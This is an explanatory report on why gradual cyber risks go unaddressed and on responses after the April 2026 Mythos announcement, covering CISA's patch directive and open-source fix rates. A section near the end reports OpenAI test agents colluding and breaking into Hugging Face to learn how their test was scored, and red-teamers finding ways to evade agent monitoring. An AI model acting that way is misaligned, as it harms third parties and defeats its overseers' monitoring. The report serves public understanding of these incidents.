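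Tan also treats a warning shot as information about *D* alone. A real accident would probably also make people doubt that AGI was safe, which would lower *π*. If both players cut their estimate of *π* from 80% to 40%, the model's formula doubles the threshold for racing from 12.5 to 25. A player whose own system caused the accident might also conclude that its rival was safer, and then a larger *D* would make it more willing to wait.

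Tan allows one exception, which covers much of what people who hope for warning shots have in mind. A disaster could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could make developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, or guarantee the loser part of the prize. In the example with *D* at 100, giving the follower 40% would raise the threshold for racing to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players combined. The model doesn't cover the political question of whether a frightened government would pass such a rule.

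### Preparing before the event

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call on governments to build an "Off Switch" now, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop dangerous AI development, for use "if and when there is political will." They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction by default. The research they propose includes emergency plans to help officials limit the damage from an AI disaster and learn the right lessons from it.

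This is close to Kingdon's view that a window of opportunity helps those who already have a solution. AES supports it, because NIST already had candidates when the DES machine made the news. CERT is a counterexample, since it was set up in twelve days with no known earlier plan. But monitoring the world's AI chips would take treaties, inspectors and probably new hardware, which nobody could arrange in twelve days. Barnett and Scher list about 400 open research questions, many of them about how an Off Switch would work, so if a warning shot came soon, the remedy would not be ready.

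The security cases support Tan's claim that fear changes little while incentives stay the same. Before Firesheep, websites would have had to pay for encryption, but their users suffered the break-ins. Few sites had adopted it despite three years of public proof that the break-ins were possible. Vendors patched faster once delay began to have consequences for them.

They give much less support to the idea that a danger everyone shares gives no one a reason to act alone, because defenders seldom face such a danger. A website that encrypts its pages protects its users even if its competitors do nothing. When Microsoft paused work on Windows in 2002, it lost some time but got safer products, which its angry customers wanted. But a country that pauses AGI development alone might, on Tan's assumptions, lose the race and still suffer the catastrophe.

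The largest difference is whether people know the remedy. Everyone who watched Firesheep knew that the fix was to encrypt the whole site, and everyone at Hamre's meeting could see that somebody needed to be in charge. Barnett and Scher say that nobody yet knows how to make sure a very advanced AI has goals compatible with human survival. If they are right, the only response to a warning shot would be to stop or slow down, and in a race each player will be reluctant to go first.

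## Why slow-building risks are neglected

Most websites did nothing about the weakness behind Firesheep for three years after a researcher publicly demonstrated it. People explain delays like this in several ways, and the explanations call for different remedies. Some concern slowness itself, such as the difficulty of noticing gradual change. Others would apply even if every danger appeared overnight. For example, people may spend too little on security because the damage falls on somebody else.

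### Shifting baselines

In a one-page essay published in 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists tend to treat the fish stocks they saw at the start of their careers as normal. The next generation starts work when stocks are smaller, and treats that level as normal instead. Each generation sees only a modest decline, so nobody notices how much has gone. Pauly called this the "shifting baseline syndrome." His evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden, where bluefin later all but disappeared.

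In Pauly's account, baselines shift as old scientists retire. Frances Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, found that baselines can shift much faster. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a word list to pick out those about weather. For each county and each week of the year, they compared the temperature with that week's 1981–1990 average.

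People tweeted more about the weather when a cold week was colder than usual, or a hot and humid week hotter than usual. But this effect faded where the same unusual weather came back year after year, and after about five years people no longer remarked on it. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

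People might have stopped remarking on the weather because they had bought warmer coats or air conditioners and no longer minded it. To check, the researchers measured the mood of tweets that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years, so people had not stopped minding the weather.

A steady trend looks flat to people who compare each year only with recent ones. If the climate warms by 0.05°C a year and people compare each year with the weather four years earlier, every year will seem 0.2°C too warm, however much the climate has warmed in total. When Frances Moore and colleagues applied the baseline they had estimated to 40 simulations of the 21st century with high emissions, about a quarter of the years seemed cooler than normal.

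Schneier and Raghavan believe that baselines are shifting for AI as they did for online privacy, and that experts are affected too. They give no figures, but suppose hacking ability doubles every five months, which is close to the published estimates, and a new model comes out every two months. Each model is then about 32% more capable than the last (2^(2/5) ≈ 1.32). After two years and twelve releases, the newest model is about 28 times as capable as the one at the start (2^(24/5) ≈ 28).

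| Newest model compared with the best one from | Growth in ability |
|---|---|
| The previous release, two months ago | 1.3-fold |
| Six months ago | 2.3-fold |
| A year ago | 5.3-fold |
| Two years ago | 28-fold |

As long as the trend lasts, someone who compares each model with the one before will see a 32% improvement every time, such as from tasks that take an expert 16 minutes to tasks that take 21. Few companies would change their budgets over that, but two years of such steps lead from 16 minutes to nearly seven and a half hours.

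Shifting baselines are a problem only when a danger builds slowly, because a sudden one leaves no time for a new normal to form. The evidence for them is good, but it comes from weather and concerns what people remark on, which may differ from what they do. Frances Moore's team says that the link between these remarks and support for climate policy is not straightforward, and that storms and wildfires may be harder to get used to than warm weeks. AI advances may also be harder to get used to than warm weeks, because companies run a publicity campaign for each new model. The remedy is simple, because anybody can keep an old measurement and compare new models with it.

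### When waiting is rational

An administrator who puts off a patch may be making a sensible choice, because a faulty patch can crash the system it was supposed to protect. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, turned this choice into a formula. An administrator should install the patch at the first time *t* when

*F*(*t*) × *R* + *K* ≤ *A*(*t*) × *B*

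where

- *F*(*t*) is the chance that the patch is faulty, given that nobody has reported a problem so far;
- *R* is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch;
- *K* is the cost of installing the patch;
- *A*(*t*) is the chance that leaving the patch off will lead to a break-in;
- *B* is the cost of recovering from a break-in.

The risk of installing a patch falls over time as other people try it and report any faults, while the risk of leaving the flaw unpatched rises as attackers learn about it and get tools for exploiting it.

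To estimate *F*(*t*), they examined 136 entries from 1999–2001 in a public database of flaws. Vendors had issued patches for 112 of these and later revised or withdrew 20 of the patches, or 18%. Half of the faulty patches were known to be faulty within about 17 days, but one took 500 days. The risk of an undiscovered fault dropped most clearly by day 10 and again by day 30, so they recommended installing patches at one of those times and called the administrator's delay "a rational choice."

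The study has some weaknesses. A revised patch did not necessarily harm anyone, and with only 20 faulty patches, the two recommended days could easily be an accident of the sample. Beattie and colleagues could not put general numbers on *A*(*t*) and left each administrator to estimate it. They also admit in a footnote that their advice would work much less well if everybody followed it, since somebody has to install a patch early to discover its faults. Co-author Adam Shostack later wrote on a mailing list that administrators remember bad patches while good ones "cognitively disappear," so they probably overestimate the risk of patching.

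Waiting to see whether a patch is bad can justify only a small part of the delays researchers have measured. A company that installed every patch on the tenth day would have been safe from Code Red, Slapper, SQL Slammer and WannaCry. Only Zotob, among the worms that relied on unpatched software, would have struck before the company patched. Fear of a bad patch does not explain why most servers in Rescorla's study were still vulnerable after six weeks.

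The formula also shows how someone can neglect a slow-building danger without making a mistake at the start. Suppose a patch costs $20,000 to install, including the risk that it is faulty, and a breach costs $2 million. Patching pays once the chance that it would prevent a breach exceeds 20,000/2,000,000, or 1%. If the chance today is 0.2%, the expected loss from waiting is only $4,000, so it is reasonable to spend the $20,000 on something else. Now suppose attackers improve steadily, so that the chance is higher for each new patch of this kind than for the last, doubling every five months.

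| Months from now | Chance of a preventable breach | Expected loss without the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | $4,000 |
| 5 | 0.4% | $8,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% | $16,000 |
| 11.6 | 1.0% | $20,000 |
| 15 | 1.6% | $32,000 |
| 24 | 5.6% | $111,000 |

A company can justify skipping these patches for almost a year. After that, the expected loss exceeds the savings, but nothing happens to alert the company to the change. After two years, it is accepting an expected loss of $111,000 each time it skips them to save $20,000.

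All security spending involves weighing costs against risks, but only a slow-building danger can change the answer without anyone noticing. Real companies are also in a worse position than the one in this example, because hardly any of them know their chance of a breach to within a factor of five, the difference between 0.2% and 1%. Redoing the calculation every few months would partly solve the problem. A deadline has a similar effect because it forces people to reconsider on a set date.

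### When somebody else bears the loss

Even a company that does this calculation correctly will count only its own losses. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that security fails at least as much because of bad incentives as because of bad technology. He wrote that problems are likely whenever the people who could protect a system are not the people who suffer when it fails.

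His best example is fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

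This is fairly strong evidence, since the banks all ran the same kind of machine under different rules. But banking in the four countries differed in other ways, and Anderson's account is a single paragraph summarizing an earlier survey. The British banks also took the problem seriously only once fraud was widespread, which fits the view that shocks drive changes in security.

Ordinary computer users have the same problem on a smaller scale. In early 2000, attackers took over large numbers of private computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that someone who would happily pay $100 to protect their own machine probably wouldn't pay even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. He proposed that operators of the networks the traffic came from should pay for the damage, which would give them a reason to make customers protect their machines.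 *Information Security Economics* describes another proposal from the same year, in which L. Jean Camp and Catherine Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution and suggested a market in vulnerability credits, similar to the one for carbon credits.

Software makers have a further reason to neglect security. People prefer programs that many others already use, so the first company to win a large market often keeps it. Anderson summarized the resulting strategy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3," and thought it perfectly rational.

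Misplaced incentives explain poor security in general, however fast the danger grows, but they also make slow dangers worse. In the example above, suppose the company bears only a quarter of the $2 million loss and its customers bear the rest. It will then wait to patch until the chance of a breach reaches 4% instead of 1%. Because that chance doubles every five months, the wait is nearly 22 months, ten months longer than if the company bore the whole loss.

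### Expecting not to be a target

Many companies neglect security because they don't expect anyone to attack them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls these companies "trailing-edge organizations." They run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. A British government survey cited in the paper found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given any staff security training in the past year. Trailing-edge organizations tend to spend much more on security after an attack.

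Murphy and Stone think vulnerable companies have mostly been right not to expect a break-in. Until recently, a break-in needed skilled people at many stages, from choosing the target to moving through its network. There have never been enough of these people to attack every vulnerable company, partly because they can earn a good living in legal software jobs and partly because the risk of prison deters some of them. So attackers have concentrated on the targets that pay best.

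AI threatens this arrangement by making attacks cheaper. Suppose that breaking into a small manufacturer takes $10,000 of a criminal's time and brings in $3,000 on average, so nobody bothers. If AI halves the cost every five months, the attack becomes profitable after about nine months, even though the manufacturer's defenses are as good as before. Many similar companies will become worth attacking at about the same time. A company that judges the danger by its own experience will see no attacks for years and then suddenly a lot of them.

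AI is gradually lowering the cost of attacks, but managers can't feel the change while their company is still unprofitable to attack. The evidence for what managers believe is weaker, because Murphy and Stone infer it from how little companies spend, and a manager who had never thought about security would spend just as little. Murphy and Stone also suspect that many companies already underestimate what a breach would cost them, in which case some of this neglect was a mistake even before AI.

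### Do repeated warnings lose their force?

People have to warn about a slow-building danger many times before it does any harm, so these warnings are especially likely to be ignored. For example, people predicted a cyber Pearl Harbor for 25 years and it did not happen, so a director who hears another such prediction may well stop listening.

Warning fatigue means responding less to warnings even though they are as reliable as they ever were. A weaker response to the tenth warning isn't proof of fatigue, because if nine warnings from the same person have been wrong, it is sensible to trust the tenth less. Most evidence cannot separate fatigue from this sensible loss of trust, and the best studies of false alarms have conflicting results even on whether the response gets weaker.

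In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornado casualties with the share of local tornado warnings that had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed coastal residents after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that an unnecessary evacuation order made little difference to whether people left the next time. People may forgive a false alarm more easily when they can see that a hurricane only just missed them.

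The evidence from computer warnings is also mixed. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users ignored 70% of warnings about a website's certificate, which were usually false alarms, but no more than about a quarter of warnings about malicious software or phishing, which were usually correct. This difference suggests that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings. But Firefox users ignored only a third of certificate warnings, so the design of the warning probably also mattered a great deal.

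One famous case is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. That spring, Israel put its forces on alert for an Egyptian attack that did not come. In October, it began full mobilization only on the morning of the day Egypt and Syria invaded. The cost of the earlier alert may have made leaders reluctant to repeat it. But Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt would not start a war before it had better weapons, which could explain the delay even if the earlier false alarm had no effect.

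Warnings about individual flaws often come to nothing. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports July research by the security firm VulnCheck, which found known attacks on about 1% of the flaws discovered by AI. An administrator who treated every such flaw as an emergency would therefore respond to about 99 with no known attack for each one that was attacked. Most of those 99 would not be false alarms in the usual sense, since the flaws were real and some escaped attack only because people patched them in time.

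Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that people learn to dismiss a particular kind of alert when it keeps being wrong. They are much weaker evidence that company boards ignored AI because they had heard too many predictions, since a board that politely acknowledges a warning every year may never have taken even the first one seriously.

### When nobody has the time or the authority

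Someone who accepts a warning still has to get an organization to act on it. Two surveys from the autumn of 2026 cover the obstacles to doing so. Both come from companies that sell security products, which have a commercial interest in showing that their customers are struggling.

For *Relentless Defense* (2026), Cisco surveyed 8,000 security practitioners. Only 21% said their organization could have a new security control working within six months, and 60% said that updating an existing control took a day or longer. Asked what would have made the biggest difference in their last incident, six in ten named an organizational problem, such as teams that didn't communicate, and the rest named a technical limitation.

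The six months also understate the full delay. *Most organizations need six months or longer to roll out new security* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that they don't include the time needed to approve and fund the control. If attackers' abilities double every five months, they would grow 2.3-fold over those six months. One security chief in India told Cisco that, during an incident, people weren't sure who was allowed to order a shutdown. The Pentagon's leaders had discovered much the same problem in 1997.

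Pogorelec is rightly skeptical of another of the survey's findings, that the highest-scoring organizations have less internal friction. Friction makes up half of the score Cisco gives each organization, so the result is almost guaranteed. The practitioners were also describing their own employers. The figures on rollout times do not depend on the score, though people in a large company may have only a rough idea of how long a rollout takes.

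The other survey is about flaws that companies know they have. The software security firm Chainguard commissioned Wakefield Research to question 1,300 security leaders in ten countries in September. *$1bn Companies Twice as Likely to Leave Critical Flaws Unpatched* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 66% of those at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue admitted to knowingly leaving serious flaws unpatched at least sometimes, compared with 27% at companies with less than $250 million.

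Size alone could produce the whole difference in the headline, even if big companies are no more careless than small ones. A big company has more software and more teams, and it counts as having left a serious flaw open if even one team has done so. If each small company has a 27% chance of leaving a serious flaw open, a company made up of four independent parts of that size would have a 1 − 0.73^4 = 72% chance. A company with $1 billion in revenue is at least four times as large as any in the smaller group.

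At large companies, 48% of the leaders said patching was too disruptive and 46% said revenue-generating work took priority. At small companies, the most common problem was difficulty testing patches, which 59% reported. These are the costs in the 2002 formula, so much of the apparent inattention may be deliberate waiting.

Seventy percent of respondents said it was easy to get a budget for defense against AI attacks, yet 39% had bought tools that they had not yet put into use, so money was not the main obstacle. Respondents were not tired of warnings, since 93% thought that senior leaders should show more urgency, but nearly two thirds said that AI-accelerated attacks had contributed at least moderately to their own burnout.

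The argument over disruption often reflects a conflict between departments. In a talk on patching, Shostack explained that organizations judge their IT staff by system uptime and their security staff by whether anybody breaks in. Installing a patch can hurt the IT staff's record, while leaving it off can hurt the security staff's. Both groups are being reasonable, and a manager above them has to decide.

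These obstacles slow all security work. They may be worse for gradual dangers, because an emergency usually prompts somebody to take charge and cancel other work, while a trend that gets a little steeper each month does not. The surveys can't confirm this because neither included separate questions about gradual and sudden dangers.

### Warnings look clear afterwards

All of these explanations assume that the warnings were good enough to act on, which scholars of intelligence have long doubted. In a 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter showed that American officials had plenty of evidence that Japan was preparing for war, including decoded diplomatic messages. But they also had evidence pointing to attacks on the Soviet Union, the Philippines and Southeast Asia. She called the useful evidence signals and the rest noise. After the attack, anyone could pick out the signals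 because they knew which ones to look for.

Her argument implies that we shouldn't judge a neglected security warning without counting the others that seemed just as serious at the time. Suppose a company receives 100 equally alarming warnings in a year, each costs $20,000 to deal with, and one of them comes true and causes a $2 million breach. The company could not have known which warning to act on, and dealing with all 100 would have cost $2 million, as much as the breach. But an investigator who looks only at the warning that came true will find that the company ignored it to save $20,000.

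The political scientist Richard Betts went further in 1978 and argued that intelligence failures are inevitable. Making a warning system more sensitive catches more real attacks but also produces more false alarms, which make people trust it less. Betts still assigned blame, writing that in the best-known failures the leaders who received the analysis usually made the worst mistakes, and the people who collected the information seldom did.

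The objection is a reason not to blame people for failing to predict a particular attack. Nobody could have known in 2024 that AI hacking would jump in April 2026, and even the trend lines AISI drew a few months before the jump were too low. The objection also applies to people who ignored warnings that gave no target, date or remedy, such as most of the talk about a cyber Pearl Harbor.

The difficulty of recognizing a warning in advance is a poor excuse for leaving out precautions that would have helped against many different attacks. Companies could keep backups and require a second proof of identity without knowing when the next worm would come. The excuse is weakest for the flaws in CISA's catalog, because the agency lists the ones that attackers are using. Organizations that leave those flaws open can't say that the warning became clear only afterwards, though they may lack staff or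 may have decided that the repair isn't worth the disruption.

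## What defenders and governments did after April 2026

The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 was a demonstration that harmed nobody, but it alarmed many people who had paid little attention to two years of gradual warnings. Over the next eight months, AI companies released stronger models, a group of AI agents broke into a real company during a test, and attacks by human criminals increased. These events make it hard to separate out the announcement's own effects after the first three months.

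### Attention that lasted

Financial regulators held meetings about the risk to banks. *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026), an article in the trade publication CRN, describes attention "and even panic" at the highest levels of industry and government.

In October, Kathryn Hall of the security firm Optiv told Alspach that "boardrooms are now listening." By her account, boards' attention had lasted longer than it usually did after the breaches in ManageEngine's survey. But Optiv benefits when boards worry about security, and boards had received new reasons to worry since April.

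### Early access and an executive order

Anthropic acted first, giving about 50 organizations early access to the model through Project Glasswing. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more. Drew Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the company later merged the project with its program for vetted security professionals, creating three levels of access.

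In June, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a licensing system in practice.

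In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether early access has helped anyone fix anything.

### The three-day deadline

On June 10, 64 days after the Mythos announcement, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells civilian federal agencies how quickly to fix flaws. CyberScoop reports that CISA linked it to AI and to the executive order of the week before. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four questions:

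- Have attackers already used the flaw, according to the KEV catalog?
- Can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack, from finding targets to breaking in?
- Does the attack give total control of the machine, rather than partial control?

A flaw that meets any three of the four criteria gets the three-day deadline, though some summaries mention it only for flaws that meet all four. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* shows this by listing all sixteen combinations.

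| Criteria the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Any three, or all four | 3 days |
| Any two, except the pair in the next row | 14 days |
| Automation and total control only | 60 days |
| KEV catalog only | 14 days |
| Public exposure only, or automation only | 60 days |
| Total control only, or none | The next major upgrade |

If a flaw is in the catalog, gives an attacker total control and meets at least one other criterion, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

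Agencies had to update their patching policies by August 7. By December 7, they must begin evaluating flaws by these criteria and fixing them on time, according to FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies cloud services for federal use. CISA (2026) also requires agencies to label every publicly reachable machine and to confirm their list of exposed addresses every quarter. As of December 5, two days before the main deadline, nobody knew how many agencies would meet it.

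The directive that created the KEV catalog in November 2021 makes a useful comparison.

| | 2021 directive | 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those attackers have used | All, ranked by four criteria |
| Shortest standard deadline | Two weeks | Three days |
| Longest standard deadline | Six months, for flaws numbered before 2021 | The next major upgrade |
| Time to update policies | 60 days | 60 days |
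| When the deadlines begin | With the first entries in the catalog | After 180 days |

CISA's 2021 directive, *BOD 22-01*, required agencies to start fixing flaws almost at once. The 2026 directive sets stricter deadlines but gave agencies six months to prepare for them. It makes three-day deadlines a rule, though they are not entirely new. The security company runZero notes that CISA had usually allowed two or three weeks but had occasionally set deadlines of one or three days without a clear reason.

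The more important change is for flaws that nobody is known to have used. If such a flaw is exposed, is easy to exploit automatically and gives an attacker total control, agencies now have three days to fix it, the same deadline that can apply to a flaw already used in attacks. The 2021 directive covered only flaws that attackers had already used, although a 2019 directive covered other serious flaws on internet-facing machines.

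The directive also lets agencies postpone many fixes. AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* reports that Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said about 1% of agencies' flaws needed fixing within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Because organizations were already falling behind on fixing flaws that attackers were exploiting, permission to postpone the least urgent fixes may help as much as the stricter deadlines.

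Postponing fixes for minor flaws carries a risk, because attackers can combine several of them into a serious attack. CISA itself warned of this in 2021, and Rocky Giglio, who runs a cloud security company, told Alspach that AI was making such combinations easier. Still, an attacker needs a way in, and the directive gives agencies at most 60 days to fix any flaw on a machine the public can reach.

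*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by lawyers at Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive doesn't say what to do when no patch exists. Butera said CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because agencies could meet it despite recent cuts to their staff and budgets. The first months of 2027 should show whether they can.

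### Who fixed what they found

Companies that used AI to search their own software fixed many flaws. Anthropic reported on May 22 that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release.

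Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, though its customers still had to install the fixes. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), the company credits language models for the volume.

Open-source projects had a harder time, because a few volunteers often maintain software that millions of people use. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and reported 530 serious flaws, of which maintainers had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but had not yet reported them. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, it or an outside security firm usually reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, and checks whether a fix already exists.

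Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90 days before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing the fixes, and maintainers were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Who owns the code seems to explain much of the difference. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for companies, built on the commercially available Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. These flaws may have been less serious than those in the open-source projects, but the companies could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to read a report.

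### The public ledger

Anthropic keeps a public record of the open-source flaws that Claude finds, with a dashboard of totals and a ledger entry for each flaw. By November 2, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

Those figures come from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) compares the 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a fix rate of about 0.6%, and calls the numbers damning.

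But the 37,966 are only candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers could not have fixed most of them, because Anthropic had not reported them.

The figure of 217 is also too low. In the German article *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked Garrity's figures against the dashboard, which counted 629 patched flaws. The dashboard includes any flaw that maintainers patched after receiving the report, even if they never replied. Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, so maintainers had patched about 12% of them.

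Earlier versions of the record show how fast maintainers were working. The May totals come from Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, and most of the September totals come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

| | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Patched, by the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
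| Marked fixed in the ledger | | 202 | 217 |

Maintainers seem to have patched flaws at a steady pace of roughly three a day since May but fallen behind, as Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day. Between September and November, the dashboard gained 208 fixes and the ledger only 15. Garrity concluded from the ledger that fixes had stalled, but it gets only occasional bulk updates, which may explain why it lags behind the dashboard. All of these counts are Anthropic's own.

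Checking is also slow. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said on October 8 that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service sends unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and that many projects are overwhelmed.

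Under this arrangement, maintainers do more of the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic and assessed 34 of them, according to Poireault. He found that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six as minor ones. Since October 26, according to Cornelißen, curl has required reports of minor and medium flaws to be made in public, because private ones were arriving in an "avalanche" from all sources.

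Cornelißen runs a similar but much smaller service, which reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws, which he credits to his team verifying each one before reporting it. He has an interest in saying so, and with only 15 projects, his team could have chosen them carefully. But the result fits the view that maintainers respond better to a few solid reports than to thousands of doubtful ones.

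### Six months on

The practitioners Alspach interviewed in October described real but uneven change. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture said that about 80% of his clients at first wanted to patch faster and "play whack-a-mole," but that by October about 80% wanted to rethink their whole approach.

For companies, the response usually meant continuously checking which of their systems an attacker could reach, then fixing the most dangerous openings first. Gary Brickhouse of GuidePoint Security said that companies were already moving this way and had expected to "ease into this," but that Mythos made them hurry.

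Hall said that progress "has significantly varied by organization," and many businesses still faced long-standing obstacles to fixing software. Cisco's survey suggests that, at most organizations, a project to add a security control that began the week after the Mythos announcement would still have been unfinished when Alspach's article came out.

All these people sell security services and mostly talk to customers willing to pay for them. A small company that did nothing after April would be unlikely to appear in their accounts, so the response was probably more uneven than they described.

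### The autumn attacks

On November 24, Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

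Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate was at least seven times higher than in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a new wave of ordinary crime could also explain part of the increase. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

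The NCSC's judgment weakens the case that defenders needed to prepare for something extraordinary, because the organizations that criminals broke into mostly lacked protections that experts had recommended for years. It also means that eight months of attention had not persuaded these organizations to adopt them. Criminals may simply have reached more of the companies that had not been worth attacking before, as Murphy and Stone predicted.

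By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers were still using about 1.4% of them. That steady share is less reassuring than it sounds, because if the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws administrators have to deal with also doubles, from about 700 to about 1,400.

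The share is lower for flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity found known attacks on only 2 of 442, or about 0.5%. At the general rate, there would have been about six. Garrity took this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers. The gap suggests a real difference, but the numbers are too small to prove one. Attackers may also have had little to gain because most people had already patched the flaws, which would be good news.

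The rise in attacks shows that whatever security defenders gained was not enough to offset what attackers gained. The response may still have prevented some attacks, but nobody can count the ones that failed because of a patch written in May.

### A second shock at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored.

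OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot." Researchers from METR and Redwood Research then spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of the agents it used internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training when they started. OpenAI said in October that it now monitors this training and every evaluation for its most capable models.

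Governments moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate advanced AI (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026), but none had become law. One would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the break-in.

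This pattern resembles the demonstrations of the 1990s. OpenAI acted within months because it could extend its own monitoring without anyone's permission, whereas passing a law requires a majority. The break-in concerned a different problem from the one Mythos had raised, and it gave hospitals and school districts little new reason to patch. But it may have kept AI hacking in the news, which would help explain why boards were still listening in October.

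### Separating the causes

CISA issued its directive before the Hugging Face break-in and the autumn attacks, so neither could have prompted it. The remaining possible explanations are Mythos, other AI progress and CISA's earlier plans.

FedRAMP moved up the deadlines for cloud companies to follow rules that it had largely written before the Mythos announcement. It first proposed the rules in August 2025, eight months before the announcement. It planned to make them mandatory on June 1, 2027, with a grace period until January 1, 2028. Six days after CISA's directive, it moved the start about six months earlier, to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027. FedRAMP also added at least one stricter rule in 2026. Without evidence to the contrary, providers must now assume that attackers can automate an exploit.

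CISA's directive probably has a similar history. It combined the directives of 2019 and 2021, and Butera credited more than eleven years of work with agencies as well as recent advances in AI. Inside Privacy reports that CISA also mentioned AI's effect on the number of flaws people were finding. Mythos was the most prominent example of that effect in June. The announcement probably made CISA act sooner and set stricter deadlines, but no published evidence shows what CISA would have done without it.

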